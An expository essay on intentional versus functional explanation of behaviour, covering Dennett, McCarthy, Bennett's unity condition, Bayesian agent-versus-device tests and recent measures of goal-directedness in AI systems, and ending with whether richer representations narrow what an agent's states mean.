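# Interpretive and Predictive Explanation of Behaviour as Agents Gain Richer Representations

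## Functional, predictive and interpretive explanation

When people explain what someone did, they usually mention something the person believed and something the person wanted. Anna left early because she thought the roads would be icy and she wanted to catch her flight. Philosophers call this everyday practice folk psychology. It works so well among people that they extend it to animals and machines: the cat wants to go out, the printer thinks it has no paper. In the printer's case the talk of thinking is a figure of speech, and an engineer could replace it with an account of what the printer does in response to which inputs. Such an account, with no mention of beliefs or desires, is a functional description. An account of behaviour by what a system believes, wants or intends is an intentional explanation. ("Intentional" is a term of art here. It covers every state that is about something,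 hopes and beliefs included, and has only a loose connection with doing things on purpose.)

Many agents are more complex than the printer but less complex than Anna. Philosophers disagree about how complex an agent must be before intentional explanation is more than a convenience, what such explanation adds to prediction, and how far an agent's behaviour can determine which beliefs and desires it has. Computer scientists took up the same questions in the 1970s. The questions have become pressing because AI systems now plan, act and produce explanations of their own behaviour, while the people who build them only partly understand how they work inside.

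### One event, three explanations

When a thermostat switches on a heater in a cooling room, we can explain the event in three ways. The first is physical. The thermostat contains a strip of two bonded metals that contract by different amounts as the air cools, so the strip bends until it touches a contact and current flows to the heater. The second is that the thermostat's switch closes whenever its temperature falls to 66 degrees Fahrenheit and opens whenever it rises to 70, and it has just fallen to 66. The third is that the thermostat believed the room was too cold and wanted it warmer. The two temperatures come from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's *Folk-Psychological Explanations*. Bennett thinks the third explanation adds nothing in this case, because he allows intentional explanation only where it unifies episodes that no single mechanical description covers.

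The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, gave these ways of dealing with an object their usual names. A person who takes the physical stance predicts from the object's physical state and the laws of nature. A person who takes the design stance ignores the physical details and assumes that the object will do what it was designed to do. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gave the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell from the outside when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. One has to go back to physics only if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium. A person taking the design stance works from a functional description, though one can also write such a description for a thing that nobody designed.

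The third is the intentional stance, in which one treats the object as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose, then predicts that it will act to further those goals in light of those beliefs. As a first rule for beliefs, Dennett proposed attributing to the agent all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation of how the agent acquired it.

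Each move, from the physical stance to the design stance and then to the intentional stance, makes prediction easier but adds an assumption. Predictions from the design stance fail when the object breaks down. Predictions from the intentional stance fail then too, and also when the object is in working order but reasons badly. *Intentional Systems* gives the example of a chess computer. By 1971 the best ones were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so a human opponent did best by asking what the most rational move would be. That seldom singles out one move, but it narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen plausible ones. The same person can switch to the physical stance to repair the machine. People can also change stance towards other people. Dennett described an asylum attendant who manages a patient who compulsively does the opposite of whatever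 anyone suggests. The attendant has stopped reasoning about what it would make sense for the patient to do and relies on a known pattern of response.

An observer can take the intentional stance towards almost anything. *Agents as Intentional Systems*, part of a 1994 survey of theories of software agents, quotes the computer scientist Yoav Shoham on the light switch, which one could coherently describe as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes that we want it to. Shoham objects that this description "does not buy us anything", since we understand the switch well enough to have a simpler one. Dennett's own example was the lectern in front of him, to which he attributed a belief that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and a desire to remain there. This correctly predicted that the lectern would stay put, but everyone already knew that it would, and he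 had chosen the belief and the desire to fit.

### Attitudes, contents and representational languages

Believing, wanting and doubting that something is the case are propositional attitudes. Each combines an attitude, such as belief, with a content, which is what the state is about and how the state represents it. The attitude and the content can vary separately. Anna may believe, fear or doubt that the roads are icy. These are different attitudes with the same content, since each is about the roads and represents them as icy. She may also hold the same attitude, belief, towards any number of contents.

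An agent's representational language is the range of contents its states can carry, together with the ways they can combine. It need not consist of words, and might include a map in an animal's brain or a pattern of electrical activity in a machine. This language is different from the one an observer uses to write down what she attributes to the agent. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) wrote out beliefs as sentences in a language chosen for the ascriber's convenience, without assuming that the machine stores those sentences in any form. When he said that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, the words "too cold" and their grammar were his, and the thermostat did not need to understand the concept.

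### Forecasts and reasons

People attribute beliefs and desires to predict what someone will do and to interpret an action by seeing what made it reasonable from the agent's own point of view. Ordinarily one attribution serves both purposes. People judge the predictive use by whether the forecasts come true.

Suppose a man carries an umbrella past his neighbour's window every weekday. She thinks he believes it may rain and wants to stay dry, so she predicts that he will carry it again tomorrow. She is right all through a wet autumn. In fact, the man has a bad knee and leans on the umbrella because he thinks a walking stick would make him look old. Her attributions predicted his behaviour but were wrong about why he carries the umbrella. Then, one rainy Thursday, he unexpectedly leaves it at home. She later hears that his daughter had offered to drive him from door to door. This explains why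 he left the umbrella behind, but she learned it too late to predict that he would.

Someone who puts prediction first could reply that a wrong reason is perhaps only one whose predictions have not failed yet. In a dry spell, the man would keep carrying his umbrella, which would show that the neighbour was wrong about his reason. This reply seems right for umbrellas, but it is less obvious that more and better predictions would always identify the agent's reason in the end.

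### Three agents

The thermostat is the simplest agent for which anyone has seriously proposed beliefs. McCarthy considered one that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the setting, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise does nothing. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on. Dennett, "going along with the gag", granted a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, including one about whether the boiler is on. He then withdrew most of this, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and the same mechanism could be connected differently to control the water in a tank. He also imagined a thermostat with eyes, ears and some knowledge of geography, which would be much harder to reconnect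 to a different task. McCarthy and Dennett differed over whether a simple thermostat has a belief about its own heating, which suggests that little in the device could settle the question.

McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to thermostats to study them, and that he defended doing so partly as a provocation. His one substantial argument for it was that the three beliefs and the goal vary less from one thermostat to another than the mechanisms for measuring temperature do.

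The second agent is a robot that the philosopher Philip Pettit first described in work with Christian List. In Pettit's *Five elements of group agency* (2023), the robot's one goal is to set upright the glasses, cups and bottles on a table top. Its receptors continually scan the objects to determine which are on their sides. When it finds a bottle lying down, it has to adjust its wheels, grasping mechanism and levers to the bottle's size, shape, distance and direction. Pettit contrasts the robot with a sunflower, which reliably turns to face the sun and so also pursues something like a goal. But the sunflower has to cope only with variation in the sun's angle, and he finds it implausible to call it an agent. The robot's state has to change with the particulars of each scene and then guide its movements as they unfold. Pettit therefore says that the robot acts on representations, of whatever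 kind those may be.

Because representing and acting are separate jobs, the robot can fail in two ways. In some lighting it may mistake a standing bottle for a fallen one, which is a failure of belief. It may also represent everything correctly and still knock a glass off the edge of the table. Knowing which failure occurred helps an observer predict what the robot will do when the lighting is better. However, the robot's representational language is poor. Its states can carry contents of the form "an object of such a shape, there, on its side", but there is no sign that they can carry anything about yesterday's bottle or why people like their bottles upright.

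The third agent is a household assistant, human or artificial, that uses language. On Saturday it switches the heater on at six, although the thermometer reads 68 and nobody is in the dining room. When someone asks why, it answers that eight guests are coming at eight o'clock and that the host's mother is always cold. No rule about 66 and 70 degrees covers this. The assistant can represent the future, absent people and another person's comfort, and combine these contents in ways it never has before. It may also have beliefs about beliefs, for instance that the host thinks the guests are coming at seven. McCarthy remarked in 1979 that the machines people had built by then rarely had such beliefs.

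Language also lets observers attribute more specific desires. Dennett asked how one could begin to attribute a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and butter and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy to a creature that could not order it. But words can also mislead observers, because speakers sometimes have to state a desire more exactly than they held it, as when a customer orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many. Stated beliefs can mislead too. A man in a bar once phoned a biologist Dennett knew to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds, and swore and hung up when told they are not. Dennett doubted that anyone could really believe that rabbits are birds without a good deal of story behind it. A separate question is how much language adds to the mind itself, beyond giving observers evidence. Pettit has since made a large claim about this in his book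 *When Minds Converse*. *Philip Pettit’s When Minds Converse* (O'Madagain, 2026) describes the book as testing whether the ability to converse can account for the capacities that distinguish human minds.

### Ascribing beliefs to a program one can read

McCarthy gave six reasons for ascribing beliefs and goals to a program even when one has its complete listing. The listing determines what the program will do in any environment, and one could find this out by simulating the program and the environment together, without using the concept of belief. If his reasons hold, ascribing beliefs does more than make up for not knowing the code.

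Three of the reasons concern what an observer can find out. Even with the program's listing, she usually cannot observe its state at a given moment, and beliefs and goals may be the easiest way to express what she does know about that state. A simulation may run a billion times too slowly, or she may not know the starting conditions of the environment, whereas she may be able to predict behaviour from ascribed beliefs without a computer. Beliefs may also support general statements about the program's behaviour that no finite number of simulations would yield. The remaining reasons have more to do with understanding and repairing the program. A structure of beliefs and goals may be easier to follow than the listing. It is also likely to be close to what the designer had in mind, so a programmer can diagnose a fault as a false belief and then read only the code she needs to find how the program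 represents that belief and what caused it. Finally, the difference between two programs may be easiest to state as a difference in what they believe.

McCarthy's best illustration of repair is the time-sharing system, a program that divided one large computer among many users. A user complains that the system will not run his job. The system may believe that he does not want to run, that he has just run, or that he has used up his quota. An engineer can often test these guesses with little knowledge of the program's internal workings. The approach worked less well in McCarthy's house. The upstairs was too hot, and he asked whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed the rooms were cold or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed the water was cold. Neither did. The hypotheses about belief gave the search some order, but a plumber had to find the fault, which was a stuck valve.

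All six reasons are, in McCarthy's word, epistemological, meaning that they come from limits on what people can learn and calculate. Dennett thought these limits were not the only reason. He was answering an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians able to predict human beings particle by particle. These Martians could foresee the exact finger movements of a stockbroker who telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. Dennett replied that they would still miss something unless they saw that indefinitely many other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. His reply shows that a purely physical prediction leaves out real patterns. It is less clear from this example that they are patterns of belief, because a simple trading program could place the same order and a functional description would cover it. Dennett's argument is stronger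 when he adds that some turning points in human affairs depend on whether people believe a certain thing, and on none of the other ways in which they are alike or different.

McCarthy also observed that ascription is most straightforward for machines of known structure, such as thermostats and operating systems, and most useful for machines whose structure people know very incompletely. For the latter, he was thinking of machines whose structure is hidden or whose program listing is too long.

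A trained neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, is hard to place on that scale. It consists of many simple arithmetic steps, and nobody writes the numbers that govern them. A training procedure starts from more or less random values and repeatedly adjusts them so that the network's outputs on a large set of examples come closer to the desired ones. Engineers with access to the finished network can print out every one of these numbers, often many billions, along with every intermediate value the network computes on a given input. But they mostly cannot say what a particular number is for, because a single number usually plays a part in many unrelated computations, and a single piece of information is usually spread across many numbers. A network is opaque in the sense that nobody has a general method for translating its numbers into what it represents or aims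 at. McCarthy's first reason therefore needs restating, since engineers can now inspect the entire momentary state but still find it hard to express in any useful way. His appeal to what the designer had in mind hardly applies, because the designers chose the training procedure and the examples but never wrote down a structure of beliefs and goals. The designers of the chess computers of 1971 could not fully predict their programs either, but somebody had written every line of those programs and could have said what it was for.

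## When a functional description is enough

Dennett did not count a lectern as an intentional system, because saying that it "wants" to stay put did not help him predict its behaviour any better. The intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what people, animals and computers will do next.

On this test, how much an attribution adds depends on what the observer could predict without it. A thermostat may puzzle its owner but not a heating engineer, and Nozick's Martians could predict even the owner without attributing beliefs. Dennett saw this problem and thought it would be intolerable if the same creature were a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one. He answered that people can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact. This answer keeps the owner a believer whatever the Martians can calculate, but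 it does not exclude the thermostat, because the stance succeeds with thermostats too. Excluding the thermostat requires comparing the intentional explanation with the best functional description there is, whether or not the observer knows it.

### The unity condition

Bennett proposed a comparison of this kind, the unity condition. His argument for it goes roughly like this:

1. Every single movement an animal makes has a physical or chemical explanation.
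2. The principles behind such explanations apply more widely, and allow more precision, than any principle about beliefs and desires. Other things being equal, then, the physical explanation is better.
3. An intentional explanation therefore has to contribute something that the physical ones leave out.
4. It contributes nothing when one mechanistic generalisation covers the same episodes.
5. It does contribute something when the episodes have a goal in common and no mechanistic generalisation covers them all, because it then groups them and supports new predictions.

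Intentional explanation is therefore legitimate only where a class of behaviours falls under a single goal but under no single mechanistic generalisation. Bennett uses "mechanistic generalisation" to mean one that links a single kind of sensory input with a single kind of movement.

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, imagined an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical, C, in the water. The rule about chemical C covers every episode, so the functional description is enough, though one could also say that the animal thinks there is food about and wants to eat. Another animal gets its food by running, swimming, climbing or digging, and a smell may set it off one day and a sound the next. These episodes share no stimulus or movement, but in each one the animal has evidence that something it can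 do will bring it food. Someone who knows this can predict that it will go after the next rabbit, even if she cannot say how.

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that, on this view, a creature with only one way of catching flies could have no beliefs or desires about catching them. Bennett accepted this for a creature that makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus, but held that a creature can have such beliefs and desires if many different clues prompt the same movement. Another critic, Donald Davidson, took Bennett to mean that an animal could lose its beliefs when scientists discovered a single mechanism behind its behaviour. Bennett replied that it matters whether a single mechanism exists, not whether anyone has found it. If an animal uses many different muscles and senses to get food, an observer can still reasonably guess that no single mechanism controls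 them all.

The account so far assumes an animal that never makes mistakes. To allow for them, Bennett considers situations that resemble the present one, given what the animal can perceive, and in which it could do something to get food. The animal counts as seeking food if it moves in a way that would probably bring food in one of those situations. Suppose a fox digs at a burrow that the rabbits left yesterday. The burrow still smells occupied, and digging at occupied burrows often brings a rabbit. The digging therefore counts as seeking food, and an observer can say that the fox falsely believes there is a rabbit inside.

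Bennett adds that the pattern must not be a coincidence. Suppose, for example, that Joe hates about forty cities, each for a different reason, and they all happen to have a ward system of government. This is no reason to expect him to hate the next such city he visits. Similarly, an animal might by accident contain forty mechanisms that each bring food. Bennett says it would be more than an accident if evolution kept the mechanisms because they bring food, or if the animal learns from experience which movements do. Either would give an observer some reason to expect the animal to pursue food in ways she has not yet seen. Bennett allows a designer to play the same role as evolution, and training a neural network plausibly does so too, when it preserves whatever changes help the network reach a certain result.

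### Why not always use chemistry?

Bennett considers four ways to justify talk of beliefs and desires when chemistry offers a deeper explanation. The first is to claim that some human movements have no chemical explanation, which he says nobody believes today. The second is to say that we often do not know the chemical explanation and must manage without it. Several of McCarthy's reasons for ascribing beliefs to programs are of this kind. They are good as far as they go, but they make belief a stopgap that better science might remove. The third is to deny that anybody needs a justification, because we may look at a thing however we like. Much of Dennett's writing sounds like this to Bennett, who thinks this explains why the thermostat example makes some readers so angry.

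He prefers to say that intentional explanation reveals patterns that a chemical explanation would leave out. This can be true even if we know the complete chemistry of every episode. Unlike the permissive answer, it also gives a reason not to attribute beliefs to thermostats.

### What the monkey wants

The same reasoning helps to settle which desire to attribute. A monkey that gives a warning cry may want the others to climb trees, or it may want them to believe that there is a leopard nearby. The second attribution is more demanding because it requires the monkey to think about other monkeys' thoughts. If the monkey calls only when its cry would send the others up trees, the simpler desire is enough to explain its calls.

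Suppose the monkey also calls when its listeners are already in the trees. Bennett points out that this is not enough to show that it wants to inform them, because it may just want them to be in trees, whether they climb or stay put. An observer needs cases in which the listeners use the information differently, some running, some freezing and some climbing, depending on where they are. If the simplest thing these cases have in common is that each listener responds appropriately to the information that a leopard is nearby, the observer has evidence that the monkey wants to inform them.

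In *How to read minds in behavior*, Bennett (1991) then raised a further problem. All those responses have the same simple physical result, that nobody gets eaten, and the monkey may want no more than that. He concluded that predators make a poor test and that a better one would involve an object the animals can use for several purposes, such as food, shelter or cracking coconuts. Many students of animal behaviour choose the simpler of two attributions as a rule of economy. Bennett thought this was good advice on our planet, where most minds happen to be fairly simple, but no substitute for looking at more behaviour. He doubted that anyone would ever have sufficient grounds to say that a nonhuman animal had tried to make another believe something.

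### The thermostat, the robot and the chess program

The thermostat fails the unity condition, because the rule about 66 and 70 degrees covers everything it does.

Pettit's robot is harder to classify because it adjusts its movements to each bottle or glass. But Bennett counts a rule with a few adjustable quantities as one generalisation. His example is a chameleon that catches flies with its tongue. If the fly's position simply sets the tongue's direction, a single mechanism is at work, and he expects thoughtful people who learn this to give up the idea that the chameleon was pursuing a goal. The same applies to a robot that merely converts a few measurements into settings for its wheels and gripper. If it could also move a plate out of the way, or use a spoon to lever up a bottle that had rolled against the wall, its behaviours would have less in common and it would be a better candidate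 for explanation in terms of goals. Pettit calls the robot an agent as it stands, so he seems to require less than Bennett does.

Judged by its moves, a good chess program meets Bennett's condition. The positions in which it castles, gives up a pawn or exchanges queens share no single arrangement of pieces, but most of its moves help its chances of winning. The condition concerns kinds of input and output, so the program can meet it even though a single program produces all the moves. The rule "play the move that leads to the best position the search can find" groups moves by their results, as a goal does. Bennett also holds that a goal-seeking animal is a cluster of mechanisms, which may share most of their parts.

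The condition cannot distinguish a program that calculates its moves from an imaginary one that looks up each move in a gigantic table. Bennett offers it only as a necessary condition, and suggests that in a real thinker the internal processes that produce two behaviours serving the same goal might be more likely to overlap. Recent writers on AI disagree about how much these processes matter. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats the usefulness of ascribing agency to AI systems as at least good evidence that they are intentional agents. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that outward performance can easily mislead when the processes behind it are unlike those of a genuine agent. The lookup table shows that good play does not prove agency. But good play in unfamiliar positions is still good evidence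 of agency, because nobody could build a table large enough for chess, so a program that plays this well almost certainly calculates something.

### Where do beliefs begin?

Bennett's condition makes agency a matter of degree. One mechanism is too few for beliefs and thousands are plenty, but he gives no number at which beliefs begin, and he describes intermediate cases as "so-so". He argues that when a property comes in degrees, some things can still lack it entirely, as a man with a full head of hair is not even slightly bald. The thermostat, likewise, is not an agent to any degree.

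The reply deals with thermostats, but it doesn't settle how to count mechanisms. Whether the bottle robot has one mechanism with several adjustable quantities or a dozen separate ones depends partly on how one describes it, and Bennett has no exact rule for deciding.

### Comparing agents and devices

One can avoid counting mechanisms by comparing predictions instead. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, gave every system two descriptions. As a device, the system follows rules that lead from inputs to outputs, which is a functional description. As an agent, it has a goal and mostly does what would achieve it. Each description covers many particular hypotheses, and the method takes a weighted average of their predictions. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent:

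P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Suppose an observer watches an animal in eight situations, each with clues she has not seen it face before. In each situation, the animal can make one of four movements. The goal hypothesis, that the animal wants food, gives the movement it makes a probability of 0.9 each time. The device hypothesis has no rule yet for these clues, so it gives each movement a probability of 0.25. Each situation therefore favours the goal hypothesis by a factor of 0.9/0.25, or 3.6, and all eight together favour it by 3.6 to the eighth power, or about 28,000 to 1. Even an observer who began with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the goal hypothesis would end with odds of about 28 to 1 in its favour.

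If the animal instead meets the same clue eight times and always makes the same movement, the device model that Orseau and colleagues used learns from the repetition. It gives the movement a probability of 1/4 the first time, 2/5 the second and 3/6 the third, rising to 8/11 the eighth time, and the product of all eight is 1/165. The goal hypothesis still gives 0.9 to the eighth power, about 0.43, so the odds in its favour are only about 71 to 1. The variety of the situations in the earlier case made the odds almost 400 times higher. If the repetition continued and the goal hypothesis stayed at 0.9, the device model would overtake it after about 120 repetitions.

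For a thermostat, the rule about 66 and 70 degrees and the goal of keeping the room near 68 predict the same switching, so the ratio is 1 after any number of episodes. When the two descriptions tie like this, Bennett prefers the functional one. Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case because the two descriptions are also about equally simple. They contrast it with the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which can choose strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas it is easy to say that it wants to win.

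The method was tested on a triangle that an experimenter moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle could respond only to the square in front of it and its own last move, which still allows more than a hundred trillion sets of rules. Described as an agent, it had a balloon as its goal. Each score below is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a description gave to the whole path, so a lower score means a better prediction.

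| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Over 200 million to 1 for device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| Roundabout way to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Towards magenta, then to green | 64.5 | 30.3 | 700 trillion to 1 for agent |
| Random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 12 to 1 for device |

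The roundabout path took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough, but the agent description still scored better because the balloon was hard to reach at all. For the path with a change of target, the result depended heavily on the starting hypotheses. The best-scoring agent model allowed the triangle to switch goals. An agent model limited to one goal scored 92.1, far worse than the device model, so an observer who had not considered a change of goal would have called the triangle a device.

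On the random path, blind guessing among four moves would score 138.6, so both descriptions did slightly worse than guessing. The method still gave a probability of 0.92 that the triangle was a device, because it only compares the two descriptions and does not show whether either predicts the path well.

The result also depends on which devices one allows. Orseau and colleagues consider allowing every device that a computer program could describe. Some of those programs plan routes to goals, so one can redescribe any agent as a device by adding a planner, which lengthens the description by a fixed amount. To distinguish agents from devices, they suggest penalising descriptions that take a long time to compute. Nozick's Martians pose the same problem, since with no limit on calculation a functional description can explain everything that the goal explained.

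### Measures of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how strongly a system's behaviour indicates a goal by comparing the predictions of a goal hypothesis with random guessing. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Under the goal hypothesis, getting the cheese has utility +1, missing it has utility −1, and the probability of each move is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). A higher β means that the mouse picks the better option more reliably, and the paper uses the β that best predicts its moves. The average log-probability of the moves is then −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

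By this measure, the lectern scores zero because it has only one option. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. But a thermostat that always switched correctly would get the full 0.69 for each decision. The measure compares the goal with chance, not with a functional description, so it does not answer Bennett's question about what the goal adds.

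In a small simulated world, MacDermott and colleagues found that even a perfect agent scored lower when they enlarged the target area from one square to four. More agents would reach a larger target without trying, so reaching it is weaker evidence of a goal. When they searched over possible goals instead of fixing one, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares and appeared to want only those. The score can also be uninformative, depending on what is measured. Any system that always responds in the same way to the same input gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. For this reason, they say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes would not reveal much. Their calculation may also become impractical for large systems. Xu and Rivera (2024) proposed an easier calculation in *Towards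 Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They ask whether a system's choices are close to the best ones for many possible goals that give rewards in only a few situations, and they tested this in toy environments.

A system can also do badly because it lacks the ability, however strongly it pursues the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore defined goal-directedness as the use a system makes of the abilities it has:

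goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring the blocks with a noisy instrument as often as it liked. Suppose random choice gives towers of 15 cm on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm, and the model manages 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness score is 1.5/2, or 0.75. To estimate what full use would achieve, Everitt and colleagues tested how accurately each model measured a block when that was its only job. They tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025. Most were not fully goal-directed, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the scores are weak evidence about current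 systems.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. One of their examples is a stone that "craves" cheese, which behaves as well as a stone can because it cannot move. They grant that the proof about goals a system cannot affect may deal with this case, but they also describe a mouse near a black hole. The mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it goes, and whether it can affect that outcome depends on how one sets up the model. In another example, a mouse that approaches cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or simply not to be hungry. They conclude that a score only measures how well a formal model fits a system. This is a good reason to take care in choosing the goals and the rival hypotheses. But once people have agreed on those, how well each hypothesis predicts behaviour is as objective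 as any other statistical result.

A more recent experiment tested whether a model could distinguish its goal from something that only looked like a goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through small mazes to a target square. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference to its performance, which counts against a simple habit such as favouring one side. When the model needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the target every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the useless key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of its attempts, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were towards it. In other mazes with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, it picked up the key 67.3 per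 cent of the time.

The goal of reaching the target square still explains most of what the model did, but not the detours. The model may have had some desire for keys, or it may simply have tended to move towards the letter K, which marked the key in its text version of the maze. One way to find out would be to mark the key with a different letter. If the detours stopped, a functional description would be enough to explain them.

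## Whether richer representation narrows what a state can mean

An experimenter could learn more about what drew the language model to useless keys by changing one letter in its maze. With simpler agents there is often nothing more to find out, because the agent does so little that its states could equally well be about many different things. Dennett argued that this ambiguity shrinks as agents gain richer representations, until in practice only one interpretation remains. But the philosophers W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam pointed out that one can reassign what every word refers to without changing whether any sentence is true, which seems to show that the ambiguity never shrinks.

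### Ways of being richer

One representational language can be richer than another in several ways, and an agent's language may be richer in some of these ways but not others. The simplest way is to draw more distinctions. McCarthy's thermostat can register that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. A thermostat with a numerical sensor could also distinguish 66 degrees from 67, and if it had a humidity sensor too, it could distinguish dry air from damp air at 66 degrees.

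A system's states may have parts that recombine. Suppose a heating system needs a warning for each of ten faults in each of ten rooms. If every warning is a separate state with no parts, the system needs a hundred states, and a new room requires ten more. If each warning combines a part for the room with a part for the fault, twenty parts are enough. Adding one part for an eleventh room then lets the system represent all ten faults there, including faults that have never occurred in that room.

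The thermostat's states are about the current temperature around it. When the household assistant switched on the heater at six, it had states about eight o'clock and about guests who were elsewhere, which its sensors were not detecting at the time. It may also have general beliefs. Unlike "the dining room warms up slowly", "rooms with stone floors warm up slowly" applies to rooms the assistant has never heated, and may be wrong about them.

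An agent that can represent possibilities can consider what would happen if nobody lit the heater, without believing that nobody will. The thermostat cannot merely suppose that the room is cold, because its "too cold" state always closes the switch. An agent with beliefs about beliefs can also represent the host as thinking that the guests are coming at seven, while itself believing that they are coming at eight.

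Public words let an agent think about things it knows only from other people. Philosophers disagree about how much an agent could think without them. Adam Pautz imagined interpreting Sally, a hominid ancestor who had no language. He thinks that someone like her, with ordinary human experiences, could not have beliefs about precise large numbers or complex philosophical theses. J. R. G. Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, answers with the example of a creature that watches sheep go into a pen, remembers each one, and closes the gate after the eleventh. If the number it aims for changes sensibly as the flock changes, its behaviour is not a fixed reflex. Williams sees no reason why a creature with a vastly better memory could not do the same with millions of sheep. In his view, language matters because it extends abilities that creatures can have without it, for example by letting people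 keep written records and reason together. His example makes a good case for beliefs about large numbers but a weaker one for beliefs about philosophical theses, because grasping a thesis is not a matter of remembering items one at a time.

### Counting propositions

The number of propositions an agent could represent grows very quickly with the number of distinctions it can draw. An agent that can draw n logically independent yes-or-no distinctions can tell apart 2^n situations. If we treat a proposition as the set of situations in which it is true, there are 2^(2^n) propositions, because each situation is either in the set or out of it.

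If the only distinction is between cold and not cold, there are two situations and four propositions. One proposition is true only when it is cold, one only when it is not, one in both situations, and one in neither.

| Yes-or-no distinctions | Situations | Propositions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |

With ten distinctions the number of propositions has 309 digits.

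An agent may be unable to believe most of the propositions that its distinctions make available. McCarthy's thermostat distinguishes three situations, which gives 2^3, or eight, propositions, but he ascribed only three possible beliefs to it. It has no state for believing that the room is either too cold or too hot without settling which. In another respect the count is too low, because it includes "the room is at 68 degrees Fahrenheit" and "the room is at 20 degrees Celsius" as one proposition. They are true in the same situations, but a person could easily believe one and doubt the other.

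An agent that can believe any of a 309-digit number of propositions can't keep a separate state ready for each, so it must build its states out of parts. Dennett noticed the same problem in engineering, where adding ten per cent more inputs, or ten per cent more words to recognise, tends to increase a system's internal complexity by orders of magnitude. Brains are finite but can learn new vocabularies and theories almost without limit, so he thought they must use some principle of representation that extends indefinitely. The only known model of such a principle was human language. He took this as a good reason to explore the hypothesis that brains contain a language of thought, but not as proof, since every version worked out by 1981 ran into the same explosion in complexity somewhere.

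When an agent can represent more propositions, there are more candidates for what any one of its states represents, so one might expect a rich agent to be harder to interpret than a thermostat.

### The enriched thermostat

Dennett argued that richer representation makes interpretation easier, at least where the question is what the agent's states are about. He started by removing the words "room", "cold" and "boiler" from the description of the thermostat. The device can then believe that the A is too F or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F it should do K. With no internal changes, the same mechanism could be attached to a float and a valve, so that A is the water in a tank, or to a speedometer and a throttle, so that A is a train. Its states concern the temperature of a room only because of one slender connection at its input and another at its output.

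An engineer could also give the device an eye that recognises people huddling and shivering. The eye has to be part of a general visual system, because a shivering detector would be one more switch that the engineer could connect to something else. The engineer could add an ear, so that people can tell the device how cold it is, and teach it enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. The device could also be allowed to choose the boiler's fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping.

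Each addition gives the "too cold" state more causes and effects. The device can enter that state after seeing people shiver, hearing a remark or checking the date, and the state can lead it to order oil or look for a draught. Most of these connections would make no sense if an engineer used the device to control a train or a water tank. After the first few additions it might still suit a greenhouse or a stable, but it would hardly suit either once it buys fuel for people who complain of the cold. Eventually, Dennett says, a single interpretation is "practically (but never in principle) dictated". The device then has beliefs about heat and about this particular room, in part because we cannot imagine another setting in which it would work.

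Richer representations narrow what a system's states can mean only if they are connected to the rest of the system. For example, a camera added to a thermostat would introduce many new distinctions, but if its pictures never affected the heater, it would not rule out any interpretation of the thermostat's existing states.

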